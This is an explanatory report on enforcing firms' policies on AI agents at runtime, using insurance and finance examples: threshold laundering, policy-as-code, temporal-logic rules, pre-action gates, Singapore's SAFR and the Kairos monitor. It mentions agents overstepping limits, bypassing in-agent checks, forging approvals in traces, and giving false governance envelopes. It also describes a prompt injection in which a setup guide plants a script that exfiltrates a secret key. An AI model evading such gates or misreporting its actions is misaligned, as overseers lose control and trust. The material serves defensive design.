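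When the small changes all affect one number, a firm can test their combined effect. Fannie Mae's *Undisclosed Liabilities and Re-underwriting Requirements* (2010) combined its separate tolerances for changes in income, debt and interest rate because all three affect the debt-to-income ratio. A lender therefore can't approve three small changes separately when together they push the ratio over the limit. A combined test works less well for an insurer's exceptions, because an expired certificate and a discrepancy in floor area have no common unit.

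### Running the gate last

An insurer might avoid threshold laundering by moving the loss gate to the end of the run, where it adds up the losses from every document and applies the referral rule to the total. Kurady and colleagues accept that this works for a single quantity. They correctly point out that such a gate is no longer a step-level check, but that is little reason not to build one.

They also argue that the solution doesn't work for several quantities at once. Losses become final after the insurer has processed the documents, the premium after it has priced the risk, and the exposure after any endorsements (changes to the terms of the policy), so they conclude that no single gate can come late enough to test all three. This seems too strong, because all three should be final by the time the insurer binds the policy. When a loan closes, Fannie Mae already has lenders compare several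 quantities with the last submission, including the debt-to-income ratio, the cash the borrower needs and the borrower's reserves. For example, a refinancing loan of $100,000 on a home worth $120,000 may grow by up to $500 without a new submission, unless the increase changes the mortgage insurance the loan needs.

A better reason to have more than one gate is that rules have different deadlines. The insurer must refer an account with heavy losses before it quotes, but it tests the insured value when it binds. A single gate at binding would find the $285,000 only after the broker had accepted a quote that the insurer should not have sent. The insurer needs a gate before each commitment, and each gate should test every rule that must hold by then. Running the gate last makes no difference to authority creep.

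The test also has to run in the same operation as the action it protects, because otherwise the data can change between the two. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Zheng and colleagues tried a guard that tested the data in one operation and wrote the change in another. When they forced other changes in between, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no guard.

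### What the usual controls can enforce

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that each of the controls firms already put around their agents is useful, but that none can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. They compare the information each control uses with the information a rule may need, which includes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done.

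A prompt makes a violation less likely, but it can't enforce a rule. An insurer can instruct an agent never to quote an account with losses above $250,000 without a referral. If the agent misreads that instruction, or text in a broker's email leads it to do something else, the prompt can't stop the quote. In the threshold laundering case, an agent could follow the instruction and still use the old total.

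Access rights do prevent actions. An agent without permission to bind policies can't bind one, whatever its prompt contains. But firms usually grant these rights for a whole category of action, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The insurer's agent needs permission to quote because most accounts don't require a referral, and the same permission lets it quote the one that does.

Limits on the details of an action help only if the firm knows the right details in advance. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. The agent needs permission to read transactions and send money, but those permissions would let it send any amount to any account. The user can't fix the recipient and amount beforehand, because the agent finds them only by reading the transaction history.

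Content filters examine the text or data at a single step. A filter can detect a social security number in an outgoing email, but not that the agent read confidential information about a deal ten steps earlier. A quote for the account with $285,000 of losses would look like any other quote. Some developers put similar checks inside the agent, but Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code could bypass them, and the firm can't audit or update them separately from the agent.

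Approval by a person is more flexible than a fixed rule because someone who sees the history of a case can use judgement. But the run may have broken a rule before it reaches the reviewer, and she may have little time for each request if there are many. If the insurer's manager sees only a premium and a note that the account passed the loss gate, she will probably approve the quote. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as a step that a rule should trigger. The firm still has to decide when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer.

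Pandey and colleagues define eight kinds of authorisation failure and conclude that approving each use of a tool does not reliably catch any of them. However, they base this on the published designs of such controls and assume that the approver sees only the current action. A reviewer who opened the whole file could catch more.

A firm can check some rules without looking at the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues list eight example policies, and three can be checked before a task starts, including whether the agent has a documented owner and is running within its permitted hours. The other five depend on the steps taken so far. One of these requires a human to approve any external action by a high-risk agent before it happens, which is similar to the insurer's rule that an underwriter must approve before binding.

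Pandey and colleagues also measured how much a control improves when it uses the history. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B a calendar task that allowed individual disclosures but limited the total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60, no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total eliminated the failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. This was a single constructed task, so the failure rates are weak evidence about insurers or banks, but the per-action guard did fail in the way the theory predicts.

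### Is it just bad workflow design?

Both worked examples could happen in ordinary software with no language model. Anyone who diagrammed the insurer's workflow could notice that documents might arrive after the loss gate had run. Kurady and colleagues classify a missing recalculation as a conventional defect, "an omitted design element", but their repair for threshold laundering is to recalculate the total and test it again, so the two problems seem much the same. Mortgage lending had rules for this situation years before anyone used AI agents, so bad workflow design seems a fair description of threshold laundering.

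Authority creep is also a design failure, because a careful designer could ask who is allowed to change the number that the router reads. But it is easier to miss, and it has a somewhat better claim to be distinct. A diagram of that workflow would show the router in the correct place, after all the data had been tidied. The problem is the combined discretion of components that the firm approved separately, each for its own purpose. A human underwriter who dismissed three exceptions on one file would know that she had done so, whereas none of the components has a record of what the others dismissed.

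Agents make both problems harder to find in advance. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, the same agent can take different steps on different runs of the same task. The designer has no single diagram to inspect, and a test that passes on one sequence of steps may not cover another. Language models also let firms automate more of the judgement calls that authority creep depends on. A firm therefore needs to test its rules on actual runs, even if it considers the underlying fault an old one.

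Nobody has measured how often these failures occur in real underwriting or lending. The cases from Kurady and colleagues are illustrations, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Both groups also have a possible commercial interest. Kurady, Grandhi and Gupta give email addresses at runctrl.ai, and their paper proposes a detector for these violations. Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation with Kyvvu B.V., whose product is their paper's reference implementation. These interests are a reason to be cautious about Kurady and colleagues' claim that compositional violations "are not edge cases", but they don't weaken the argument about missing evidence, which Pandey and colleagues, from two British universities, also make. An insurer could check how often the failures occur in its own business by recalculating the total losses for each account it quoted automatically last year and counting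 how many accounts should have gone to a manager.

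## Writing a policy so that a machine can test it on a run

Before the insurer can recheck last year's accounts, someone has to settle exactly what its referral rule means. The manual says only that an underwriter must refer an account to an underwriting manager before quoting if its losses over the last five years exceed $250,000. Underwriters fill the gaps in that rule from experience, but for a program someone has to fill them in advance, and several of the choices change which accounts go to the manager.

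### From a sentence to a test

Taken literally, the sentence only requires the referral to come before the quote. An agent could comply by referring an account and sending the quote a second later. The insurer presumably wants the manager's approval before the quote, so the test should look for that approval in the trace.

Each event has to correspond to something the software records, which can be difficult to arrange. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a rule checker. They sorted the agents' tools into classes, such as payments and deletions, by keywords in the tools' names. The results matched their hand labels exactly for 47 of 54 tool names. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it also matched unrelated Slack tools. A firm that builds its own tools can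 avoid this guesswork by having each tool write an explicit event to the trace.

Each event also has to identify the case and the person. Otherwise a manager's approval of a bakery's account could count as approval of the furniture maker's. For payments, Kekatos and colleagues propose tying each approval to the exact payee and amount. An equivalent approval at the insurer would record the account, the file version, the approver, and whether she had a manager's authority that day.

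The rule should also define the quantity it checks. "Losses" could mean only what earlier insurers have paid, or also what they have set aside for open claims. The five years could run back from the quote or from the start of the policy, and a claim could count by the date of the fire or the date someone reported it. The rule should also specify the sources and which document prevails if they conflict. Kurady and colleagues point out that even a recount from the original documents can go wrong if one loss appears under two claim numbers or two documents give different totals.

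Sometimes a source that a rule depends on is missing altogether. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. An insurer could likewise treat a complete set of loss runs as an assumption.

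Finally, the author has to collect the exceptions, which may be in another chapter of the manual or only in people's heads. Perhaps the insurer ignores losses at a site that the customer has since sold. The rule then needs to state what evidence proves the sale and who may accept it. With these choices made, the sentence might become:

> If an account's claims total exceeds $250,000 when an agent issues a quote, the trace must already contain an approval of that account by someone who held an underwriting manager's authority at the time. The claims total is the sum of the paid and reserved amounts of all distinct claims on the account with a date of loss in the five years before the quote, excluding claims at sites that an underwriter has confirmed as sold.

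This is still English, but two programmers working from it should now produce tests that agree.

### Rules about the current request

Policy-as-code languages keep a firm's rules in files separate from its applications. An application describes a proposed action to a policy engine, which returns a decision. Rego, the language of an engine called Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, are two examples. The agent's $10 million limit takes a few lines of Rego:

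```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "bind"
    input.account.insured_value <= 10000000
}
```

The engine refuses a request unless both conditions in the braces hold. This works well for an authority limit because the request contains all the information needed to apply the rule.

The approval rule is different because it depends on earlier events. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design" and leaves rules about the order of actions to future work. A developer can get round this by adding a field such as "approved: true" to the request, but other code then has to work out whether the approval still stands, so that code contains the real rule. With Rego, the developer could instead pass in the whole trace and search it, but would have to program the meaning of words like "since"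 by hand.

### Rules about order

Temporal logic adds operators for order to the usual "and", "not" and "implies". Its past-time operators look backwards from the current event, which suits rules about what must already have happened. For example, ONCE is true if something happened at the current event or any earlier one. For an account over the loss threshold, the referral rule becomes:

```
quote implies ONCE approval
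```

In its simplest form, this logic only has statements that are true or false at each event. It has no variables for accounts, people or amounts, so it can't express that the person who approved an account must be different from the person who entered it. It also can't add up claims or measure how much time has passed, so an approval from last year counts as much as one from this morning. Xiao and colleagues, who use a related logic, have the monitor keep counts and totals outside the formula. The formula receives only the result of a comparison, such as whether an agent has used a tool more than five times.

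### Rules with data, time and sums

Metric first-order temporal logic adds the missing variables and a clock. Kekatos and colleagues used it with an existing checker called MonPoly. In one of their rules, an agent may export data only if it obtained consent in the previous 24 hours, so an export passes 12 hours after consent and fails after 48. Another rule limits how many times an agent may operate a device within six hours. MonPoly's version of the logic can also compute sums. If the insurer's approvals lapse after 30 days, the referral rule might look like this:

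```
for every account a:
    quote(a) and total_losses(a) > 250,000
        implies ONCE[within 30 days] manager_approval(a)
```

Here `total_losses(a)` is the sum defined earlier. To apply the five-year period, the rule has to compare the date of each loss, supplied as data, with the date of the quote. The clock would not work for this because it measures when events entered the trace. A nine-year-old claim that the agent read this morning would fall inside a five-year window measured by the clock.

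This logic still can't be used to check what a piece of text means, and Kekatos and colleagues exclude such rules from their method. A formula checked on one run also can't compare that run with another, so it can't detect the leak by the scheduling assistant whose offers revealed why its user was busy. A time limit can't be checked without timestamps. None of the three public collections of agent runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined had real timestamps, so they wrote their own logs to try out the timed rules.

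Rules about the future are hard to test during a run in any of these logics. Suppose a rule requires a manager to answer every referral eventually. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) observes that nobody can show a breach of such a rule until the run has ended. Requiring an answer within two working days makes the rule testable sooner.

### The approval rule, event by event

Suppose the manual states the insurer's approval rule as "no binding unless an underwriter has approved and nothing material has changed since". ONCE is too weak for this, because it would remain true after the broker had doubled the insured value. The rule needs another past-time operator, SINCE. The expression "p SINCE q" is true if q happened at some point, now or earlier, and p has been true at every event after it. Treating every amendment as material for the moment, the rule is:

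```
bind implies (no amendment SINCE approval)
```

A program can evaluate the part in brackets by keeping track of a single yes-or-no value, which starts at "no". An approval sets it to "yes", an amendment sets it to "no", and no other event changes it. The program reads the value when the agent tries to bind the policy. The table shows the value during a run with one approval, then during the same run with a second approval before binding.

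| Event number | Run with one approval | Does an approval stand? | Run with a second approval | Does an approval stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refer | No | Refer | No |
| 2 | Approve | Yes | Approve | Yes |
| 3 | Amend | No | Amend | No |
| 4 | Bind | No, so the run breaks the rule | Approve | Yes |
| 5 | | | Bind | Yes, so the run keeps the rule |

The amendment at event 3 cancels the approval but does not violate the policy, because brokers may correct their submissions. If the broker had withdrawn after event 3, the first run would have complied.

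For real use, the formula needs the account and the approver as variables:

```
for every account a:
    bind(a) implies
        (no amendment(a) SINCE approval(a, u) by an authorised underwriter u)
```

This rule can still pass a run in which the underwriter approved an outdated file. Suppose she opens the file at 10:00, an amendment arrives at 10:05, and she clicks "approve" at 10:10 without refreshing the page. No amendment follows the approval, so the run passes, even though she hasn't seen the amendment. The approval event should therefore record which version of the file she opened, and the rule should ignore approvals of any version but the current one.

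### Terms that need judgement

The worked example avoided the word "material" by letting every amendment cancel the approval, even a corrected postcode.

The insurer could replace the word "material" with a list of conditions. An amendment might count as material if it adds a location, adds a claim or changes the insured value by more than 5%. A program can test these conditions, and brokers can predict the result. However, the list would miss a furniture maker that starts storing solvents.

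Alternatively, a person or a language model can judge whether each amendment is material. Elkoussy and Perez's language has "open predicates", which are places in a formula where the user supplies a test. Their example tests whether a number is even, but a test for "material" could go in the same place. The verdict on the run then depends on that judgement, and a wrong one can let the agent bind the insurance policy even when the logic is applied correctly. Kurady and colleagues want a model used as a checker to work from the text of the policy rather than from learned precedent, so that it doesn't repeat the judgement of the component it checks.

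The rule also has to cover amendments that nobody has judged yet. For a rule about binding, it is safer to require a finding of "immaterial" for each amendment, which holds the account until someone has judged them all. A test that only looks for amendments judged "material" would miss the unjudged ones. The trace should also show who made each finding and under what authority. Otherwise the clean-up components from the authority creep example could mark every amendment immaterial.

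To test "nothing material has changed since", the judge should compare the current file with the approved one, not with the previous version. Suppose the underwriter approves the factory at $6 million and the broker then raises the value by 4% three times. Each change is within a 5% tolerance, but the insured value is now about $6.75 million, 12.5% above what she approved. The monitor that Xiao and colleagues describe can run this test because it can store a value from an earlier event and compare it with a later one.

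### Errors in translation

Someone has to translate the written policy into logic. Researchers have measured how well language models do this, and the results depend heavily on which part of the translation they measure.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates the logical form of a sentence from the things it refers to. When those things were replaced with placeholders, as in "prop_1 until prop_2", the best system translated every sentence in the paper's three new test sets correctly. The system then had to connect each placeholder to a condition that the software tracks, for example by recognising that a "glass for alcoholic beverage" is the object called `wine_glass`. When this step was included, the best system's accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. The sentences came from 43 templates about warehouse robots,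 rescue missions and traffic lights. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1-mini, so current models may well do better. The insurer's manual posed the same difficulty, because its grammar was easy to translate but "losses" was hard to connect to a specific condition.

Automatic checks on the finished formula catch only some of the errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a fairly small model on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen technical fields, each paired with a formula. On new requirements, 86% of its formulas passed a check that they were neither contradictory nor trivially true, but only 28% were logically equivalent to the reference formula. So at least 58% passed the check but meant something different from the reference.

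Translation into policy-as-code has done better, though on an easier test. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) used a Claude model to turn 372 statements about who may access what into Rego. The model produced a correct rule for 15.3% of the statements with a single prompt, and for 50.3% with a staged process that first extracted the person, action, resource and conditions. Much of the difference came from statements for which the system produced no rule. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the single prompt scored 74.0% and the staged process 90.9%.

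The study counted a rule as "correct" if it compiled, passed a style check and passed automatically generated tests. A rule could do all three without meaning the same as the sentence it came from. The staged process builds its tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, so a misreading can end up in both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe typical errors in rules written straight from a prompt, many of which make a rule too lenient. The model drops a condition such as "for their team", or turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. If an insurer's policy required approval by the assigned underwriter, the generated rule could accept approval by any underwriter and still run without errors.

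The wording of a policy also affects how accurately a model can apply it. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on requests to change access rights. Several were almost perfect on simple requests that needed no context, but accuracy fell as the wording became more abstract. A manual contains both kinds of wording, so a model should apply "above $10 million" easily but will probably get "substantive review" wrong.

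Another possible measure is how much of a policy the rules cover. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for only 23 of them. With the benchmark's standard tools, the generated rules blocked all 89 ordinary-task runs in which an agent tried to change a record. This is weak evidence that the translation was accurate. The blocks may have been correct, because the policy requires confirmation before any change, but a mistranslated rule that blocked every change would have achieved the same score.

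*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats coverage (every requirement has a rule) and faithfulness (each rule means what its requirement says) as separate obligations. Its pipeline first splits a policy into numbered requirements so that someone can spot any without a rule. A model then translates each rule back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the pipeline compares the translation with that requirement. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check that sends doubtful rules to a person along with the source sentence. Its evaluation judged the output for 714 sentences by meaning, because requiring an exact match with one annotator's rules would have marked some good translations as wrong.

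Example runs are another good check, and reviewers don't need to read logic to use them. English and colleagues pair each formula with one run that satisfies it and one that breaks it. An underwriter could look at the two runs in the table above and say which should pass. If the formula gives a different result, either the formula or her judgement is wrong.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing their rules directly in terms of the agent's tools. An insurer with a few dozen authority and referral rules could probably do the same, perhaps using a model for the first draft. The work is small compared with the damage a too-lenient rule can do if nobody notices it for a year.

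### Versions and conflicts

Rules change while runs are in progress. Suppose the insurer lowers the agent's limit from $10 million to $8 million on 1 July. The agent quoted a $9 million account on 28 June, and the broker accepts on 2 July. The insurer tests this limit at binding, so the new figure applies and the agent has to refer the account to a person. If the insurer wants to let agents honour outstanding quotes, it has to write an exception with an end date. Kurady and colleagues include a store of versioned policies and exceptions in their proposed detector for this reason. An audit of past runs should use the rules in force at the time.

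The event definitions need versions as well. If a software update renames "amend" to "endorse", the approval rule will no longer detect amendments, and every run with an old approval will pass. Repeating the two example runs after each update, using the tools' current event names, would expose the problem.

As the rules accumulate, some will conflict. Xiao and colleagues check whether each rule can be satisfied, then look for conflicts across the whole set. Mondl and colleagues use Cedar's tools to flag rules that contradict each other or have no effect. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, which is a sensible default for enforcing a policy.

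That default doesn't help when two rules impose duties that clash only in some cases. One rule might require a manager to decide every referral within two days, while another forbids a decision before the inspection report arrives. Most runs can satisfy both, so a check for outright contradiction would find nothing, but a run can't satisfy both if the report takes a week. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses a model to convert a policy into a logic program with conditions and exceptions, which may allow more than one outcome for the same case. When it does, an insurer could send the case to a person. A written order of precedence, like the one in the Lloyd's letter of authority, settles other conflicts in advance.

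## Checking an action against the run's history before it takes effect

Once the insurer has written its rules as tests, it can stop a bad quote only by running them after the agent decides to send the quote and before the broker receives it, at a point the agent can't bypass.

### What happens at the gate

Take the moment when the agent tries to bind the furniture maker's policy. The agent produces a request that contains the action, the account number and the premium. The request goes to a gate, here a separate program outside the agent's control, which works through five steps:

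1. It converts the request into a standard form, so that "$18,000" and "18000.00 USD" count as the same premium. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a gate of this kind, uses standard forms so that the same action always gets the same answer under the same state and policy.
2. It reads the history of the case from the insurer's own records.
3. It applies the version of the policy now in force.
4. It allows the action, refuses it, amends it, or holds it until a person has answered. An amendment might send the account to the underwriting manager instead of binding it.
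5. It records the request, the facts it used, the policy version and the result, then tells the agent what happened. An agent that didn't know about a refusal might write to the broker as if the cover were in force.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a short list of values for each run and updating it after every step, so the gate doesn't need to reread the whole trace each time. For this account, the list could contain the claims total, the insured value, the current file version and whether an approval stands. Looking these up takes very little time compared with a call to a language model. However, the gate can only use what someone decided to keep. If the list included the number of open exceptions but no record of the removed ones, the gate would miss authority creep.

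### When a firm can rely on the gate

The agent must have no way to take an action without going through the gate. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent chooses whether to call the policy engine. In the product they describe, agents call the engine before each step, so how well it enforces policy depends on whether the surrounding software makes that call or leaves it to the model. An agent that can write code may also bypass the gate by contacting another system directly. The insurer can prevent direct access to its insurance policy system by giving the password only to the gate.

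The email tool is easy to overlook, but it needs a gate too, because an email telling the broker "you're covered from midnight" might commit the insurer even though the agent never touched the policy system. A firm that rents an agent from a supplier may have nowhere to put a gate. If the supplier provides only logs, the firm can find violations afterwards but can't prevent them.

The agent must also be unable to change the gate or the records it reads. If the agent writes "approved" into the trace, the gate is only testing the agent's account of events. The approval should come from the system where the underwriter signed in. Kaptein and colleagues also propose registering a digital fingerprint of each agent's prompt and tools and checking it at the start of every task, so that a changed agent can't run under an old registration.

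These precautions matter even if nobody expects an agent to misbehave. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents don't plan around the controls on them, but called the assumption fragile. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a case of agents compromising systems far outside their task. A firm would be unwise to rely on authority limits that work only if agents don't try to get around them.

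Finally, organisations have to decide what happens when the gate fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that blocking is the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the guarantee, and that a gate which doesn't respond in time should count as a block. This is right for binding a policy or refusing treatment, but less obviously right for everything an agent does, because an outage at a health plan would also hold up approvals and keep patients waiting. During an outage, the plan could block the agent's final decisions but keep routing cases to staff, who can then work by hand.

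### From the history to a number

Kaptein and colleagues describe each policy as a function with four inputs:

```
policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, organisational state)
    → probability of a violation, from 0 to 1
```

The agent input includes the agent's registered purpose and owner. The path contains the completed steps with their inputs and outputs. The proposed action has an input but no output, because it hasn't happened yet. The organisational state includes facts from outside this run, such as which other agents have read confidential data about a deal. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

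For most rules, the number is 0 or 1. The insurer's approval rule returns 1 if the agent proposes to bind and no approval is in force, and 0 otherwise. A rule returns a fraction when the facts are uncertain, for example when the agent may have missed a claim on a blurred page or when it is unclear whether an amendment is material.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each one is *not* violated and subtract the result from 1:

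```
combined score = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)
```

Kaptein and colleagues warn that many small scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. For example, ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.40. Another problem is that the formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and in underwriting they often aren't. Suppose one missed claim would break both the loss rule and a pricing rule, and each policy returns 0.5 because of it. The true probability of a violation is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75.

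### From the number to a decision

The firm then sets two cut-offs for the score. The gate allows an action that scores below the lower cut-off. If the action scores above the upper one, the gate blocks it, ends the task and alerts someone. If the score falls in between, the gate pauses the run to give the agent a hint, request a person's approval or notify someone responsible. Kaptein and colleagues call this "steering". A manager's approval becomes part of the path, so the same policy returns a lower score when the agent tries again. For the insurer's referral rule, steering makes more sense than blocking even at a score of 1, because the account may be good business that needs a manager's decision.

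A simple cost comparison can set the lower cut-off. If a manager's review costs the insurer $60 and a missed referral costs it $5,000 on average, a review pays for itself when the probability of a missed referral is above 1.2%, assuming she always catches the problem. Kaptein and colleagues instead start from a risk budget, which limits the expected number of violating tasks across all the firm's agents. The firm tries to complete as much useful work as possible within that budget, because a gate designed only to stay within it could block everything.

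Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a budget of 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. An insurer with 200 tasks in progress would need an average score of 0.0005 per task, or one violation in 2,000. To check a rate that low, it would need tens of thousands of runs that someone had already judged for violations. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that such data don't yet exist at the necessary scale, and that the scores in their product measure seriousness and aren't calibrated probabilities. For instance, one of their example policies returns 0.6 if an agent has read data with a sensitivity of 6 out of 10 and tries to send something outside the firm, but nobody has established that 60% of such messages are violations.

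For now, a firm should use a fractional score only to rank cases. It can run a new policy without acting on the results, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend, and see how many good accounts the policy would have stopped. A budget is also unsuitable for some rules. A Californian health plan, for instance, can't permit a set number of medical denials that no clinician decided.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

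On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design that uses categories where Kaptein and colleagues use a probability. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

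Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how SAFR works. An agent submits each proposed action in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. SAFR first matches the agent to a register. A "disposition engine" then compares the action with the firm's controls, which can come from regulation, internal policies, product rules or a customer's instructions, and returns one of four results: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. An action marked "observe" goes ahead, but the firm flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. SAFR records every decision in a tamper-evident log.

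A firm tunes the engine using five factors: whether it can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly a customer could be harmed, how sensitive the matter is to regulators, and how unusual the action looks. The factors come from *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a post on the site of a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between systems. Reversibility is a useful addition because a 5% chance of a mistake calls for less caution in a quote that the insurer can still withdraw than in a bound policy, even though the probability is the same for both. Kaptein and colleagues say that a firm could easily add costs to their version.

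The envelope is SAFR's weak point because the agent itself declares the tool calls, data and checks that led to the request. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could produce a false but internally consistent account. He suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of traffic. His company sells this service, but the advice is sound. Even an accurate envelope can be incomplete. In the threshold laundering case, it would correctly support the early total, so the insurer would still need a control that recalculates the losses from every document on the account.

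SAFR is an industry paper. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't predict what future guidance will require. *Singapore*, a briefing from another law firm, Charltons Quantum, still advises firms to expect inspectors to ask about it. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that industry members have already used the framework for routine payments within set mandates, document reviews in wealth management and drafting material for clients.

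### What a gate can enforce

Even a well-built gate with good information cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program step by step, and can only halt it before a bad step, can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. It must be possible to judge each run without comparing it to others. The monitor must be able to decide without knowing the future. Any run that breaks the rule must do so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it.

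Rules with these features are *safety properties*, which roughly means they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file, much as the insurer's gate tracks whether an approval is still in force.

A rule that an applicant's ethnicity must not influence the price is not a safety property, because testing it means comparing the run with one for an applicant who differs only in ethnicity. "Every referral is eventually decided" is not a safety property either, because a manager could always decide a pending referral later.

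If a rule sets a deadline, such as "every referral is decided within five days", a run that misses it has broken the rule permanently, so Schneider classifies maximum waiting times as safety properties. A gate still can't enforce the deadline. Schneider shows that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, but they can't enforce all of them.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A monitor can prevent a login, for example, so it can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failed attempt. But it can't enforce a requirement to deliver something within three minutes of a request, because it can observe the passage of time but not stop it.

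So for each of its rules, the insurer should ask which event would break it:

| Rule | Event that breaks it | Can the gate prevent that event? |
|---|---|---|
| Refer losses above $250,000 before quoting | The agent sends a quote without a manager's approval | Yes |
| The agent may not bind above $10 million | The agent binds the policy on its own authority | Yes |
| An underwriter must approve a referred account before binding | The agent binds with no valid approval | Yes |
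| Decide every referral within five days | The fifth day ends | No |

The loss rule belongs in this table only if it concerns claims that the insurer has received. If it covered every loss the furniture maker had suffered, the quote could look correct when it went out, and a document still in the post could then reveal a breach. The insurer can't prevent that document from arriving, so it can only test the claims it has received, once before the quote and again before binding.

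Basin and colleagues also expect a gate not to interfere with compliant runs. Without that condition, enforcement is easy because, as Schneider points out, enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too. An insurer that referred every account to a manager would never miss a required referral, but it would have little use for the agent.

### Could a gate make the decision itself?

Later researchers gave monitors more power. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) surveys this work, in which a monitor may suppress a program's actions, insert actions of its own, or do both. A monitor that can do both is called an *edit automaton*. A gate that catches a quote, gets a manager's approval and then sends the quote uses both powers, because it suppresses the quote and inserts it later.

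An edit automaton could meet the five-day deadline, but doing so would break the authority rule. If no manager had answered by the last hour, the gate could insert a decision to decline the account, and the log would show a decision within five days. The insurer introduced referrals because it wanted a manager to decide, and here the gate would have decided instead.

The gate can remind the manager on day three, pass the case to her deputy on day four and report a breach on day five, which makes a timely decision more likely. The insurer could also add a rule that the gate can enforce, such as "no quote on a referral that has waited more than five days until a manager has looked at it again". That protects the insurer from quoting on stale information but doesn't help a broker who is waiting. Meeting the deadline mostly depends on having enough managers.

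### Holding an action until the last moment

Kairos, the system that Hempel and colleagues presented in October 2026, can delay a decision on an agent's request, whereas a gate that can only allow or refuse must decide immediately. Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine and places a monitor on its connections to the outside world. The monitor can release, refuse or defer an effect. A deferred effect stays inside the virtual machine while the agent continues, and someone or something must decide on it before it becomes irreversible.

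Hempel and colleagues designed the Kairos monitor against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In their example, a setup guide instructs a programming agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the instruction alone doesn't show whether the script is harmful. The monitor defers the installation and lets the agent work on a private copy of the files. When the agent next saves its code, the script runs and tries to send out a secret key. The monitor blocks the transmission and now has enough evidence to discard the script.

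How long Kairos can hold an effect depends on what the agent needs next:

- It stages a change to a file in a private copy, which it can later apply or throw away.
- It can delay an outgoing request if the agent only needs to know that the request succeeded. The agent receives a stand-in reply and carries on.
- It must decide immediately on a request whose real answer the agent needs, such as one that fetches a document.

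In Kairos, a written policy settles most cases by checking where the important values came from and whether the data may go to its destination. The rest go to an "oracle", which can be a person or a language model. The oracle can release only what the policy deferred, and it can't overturn a refusal. Kairos treats an unreadable reply or a failed call as a refusal.

Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees whatever the agent does: every effect passes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before release, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These hold only if every connection is monitored and the monitor and its host machine work correctly. They don't cover whether the oracle releases the right effects.

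The same approach would help with threshold laundering. The insurer's gate could hold the quote while the agent works through the remaining documents, so that any late claim among them is counted before the quote goes out. An hour's hold would not catch a claim that arrives a week later, and for that the insurer relies on the second test at binding.

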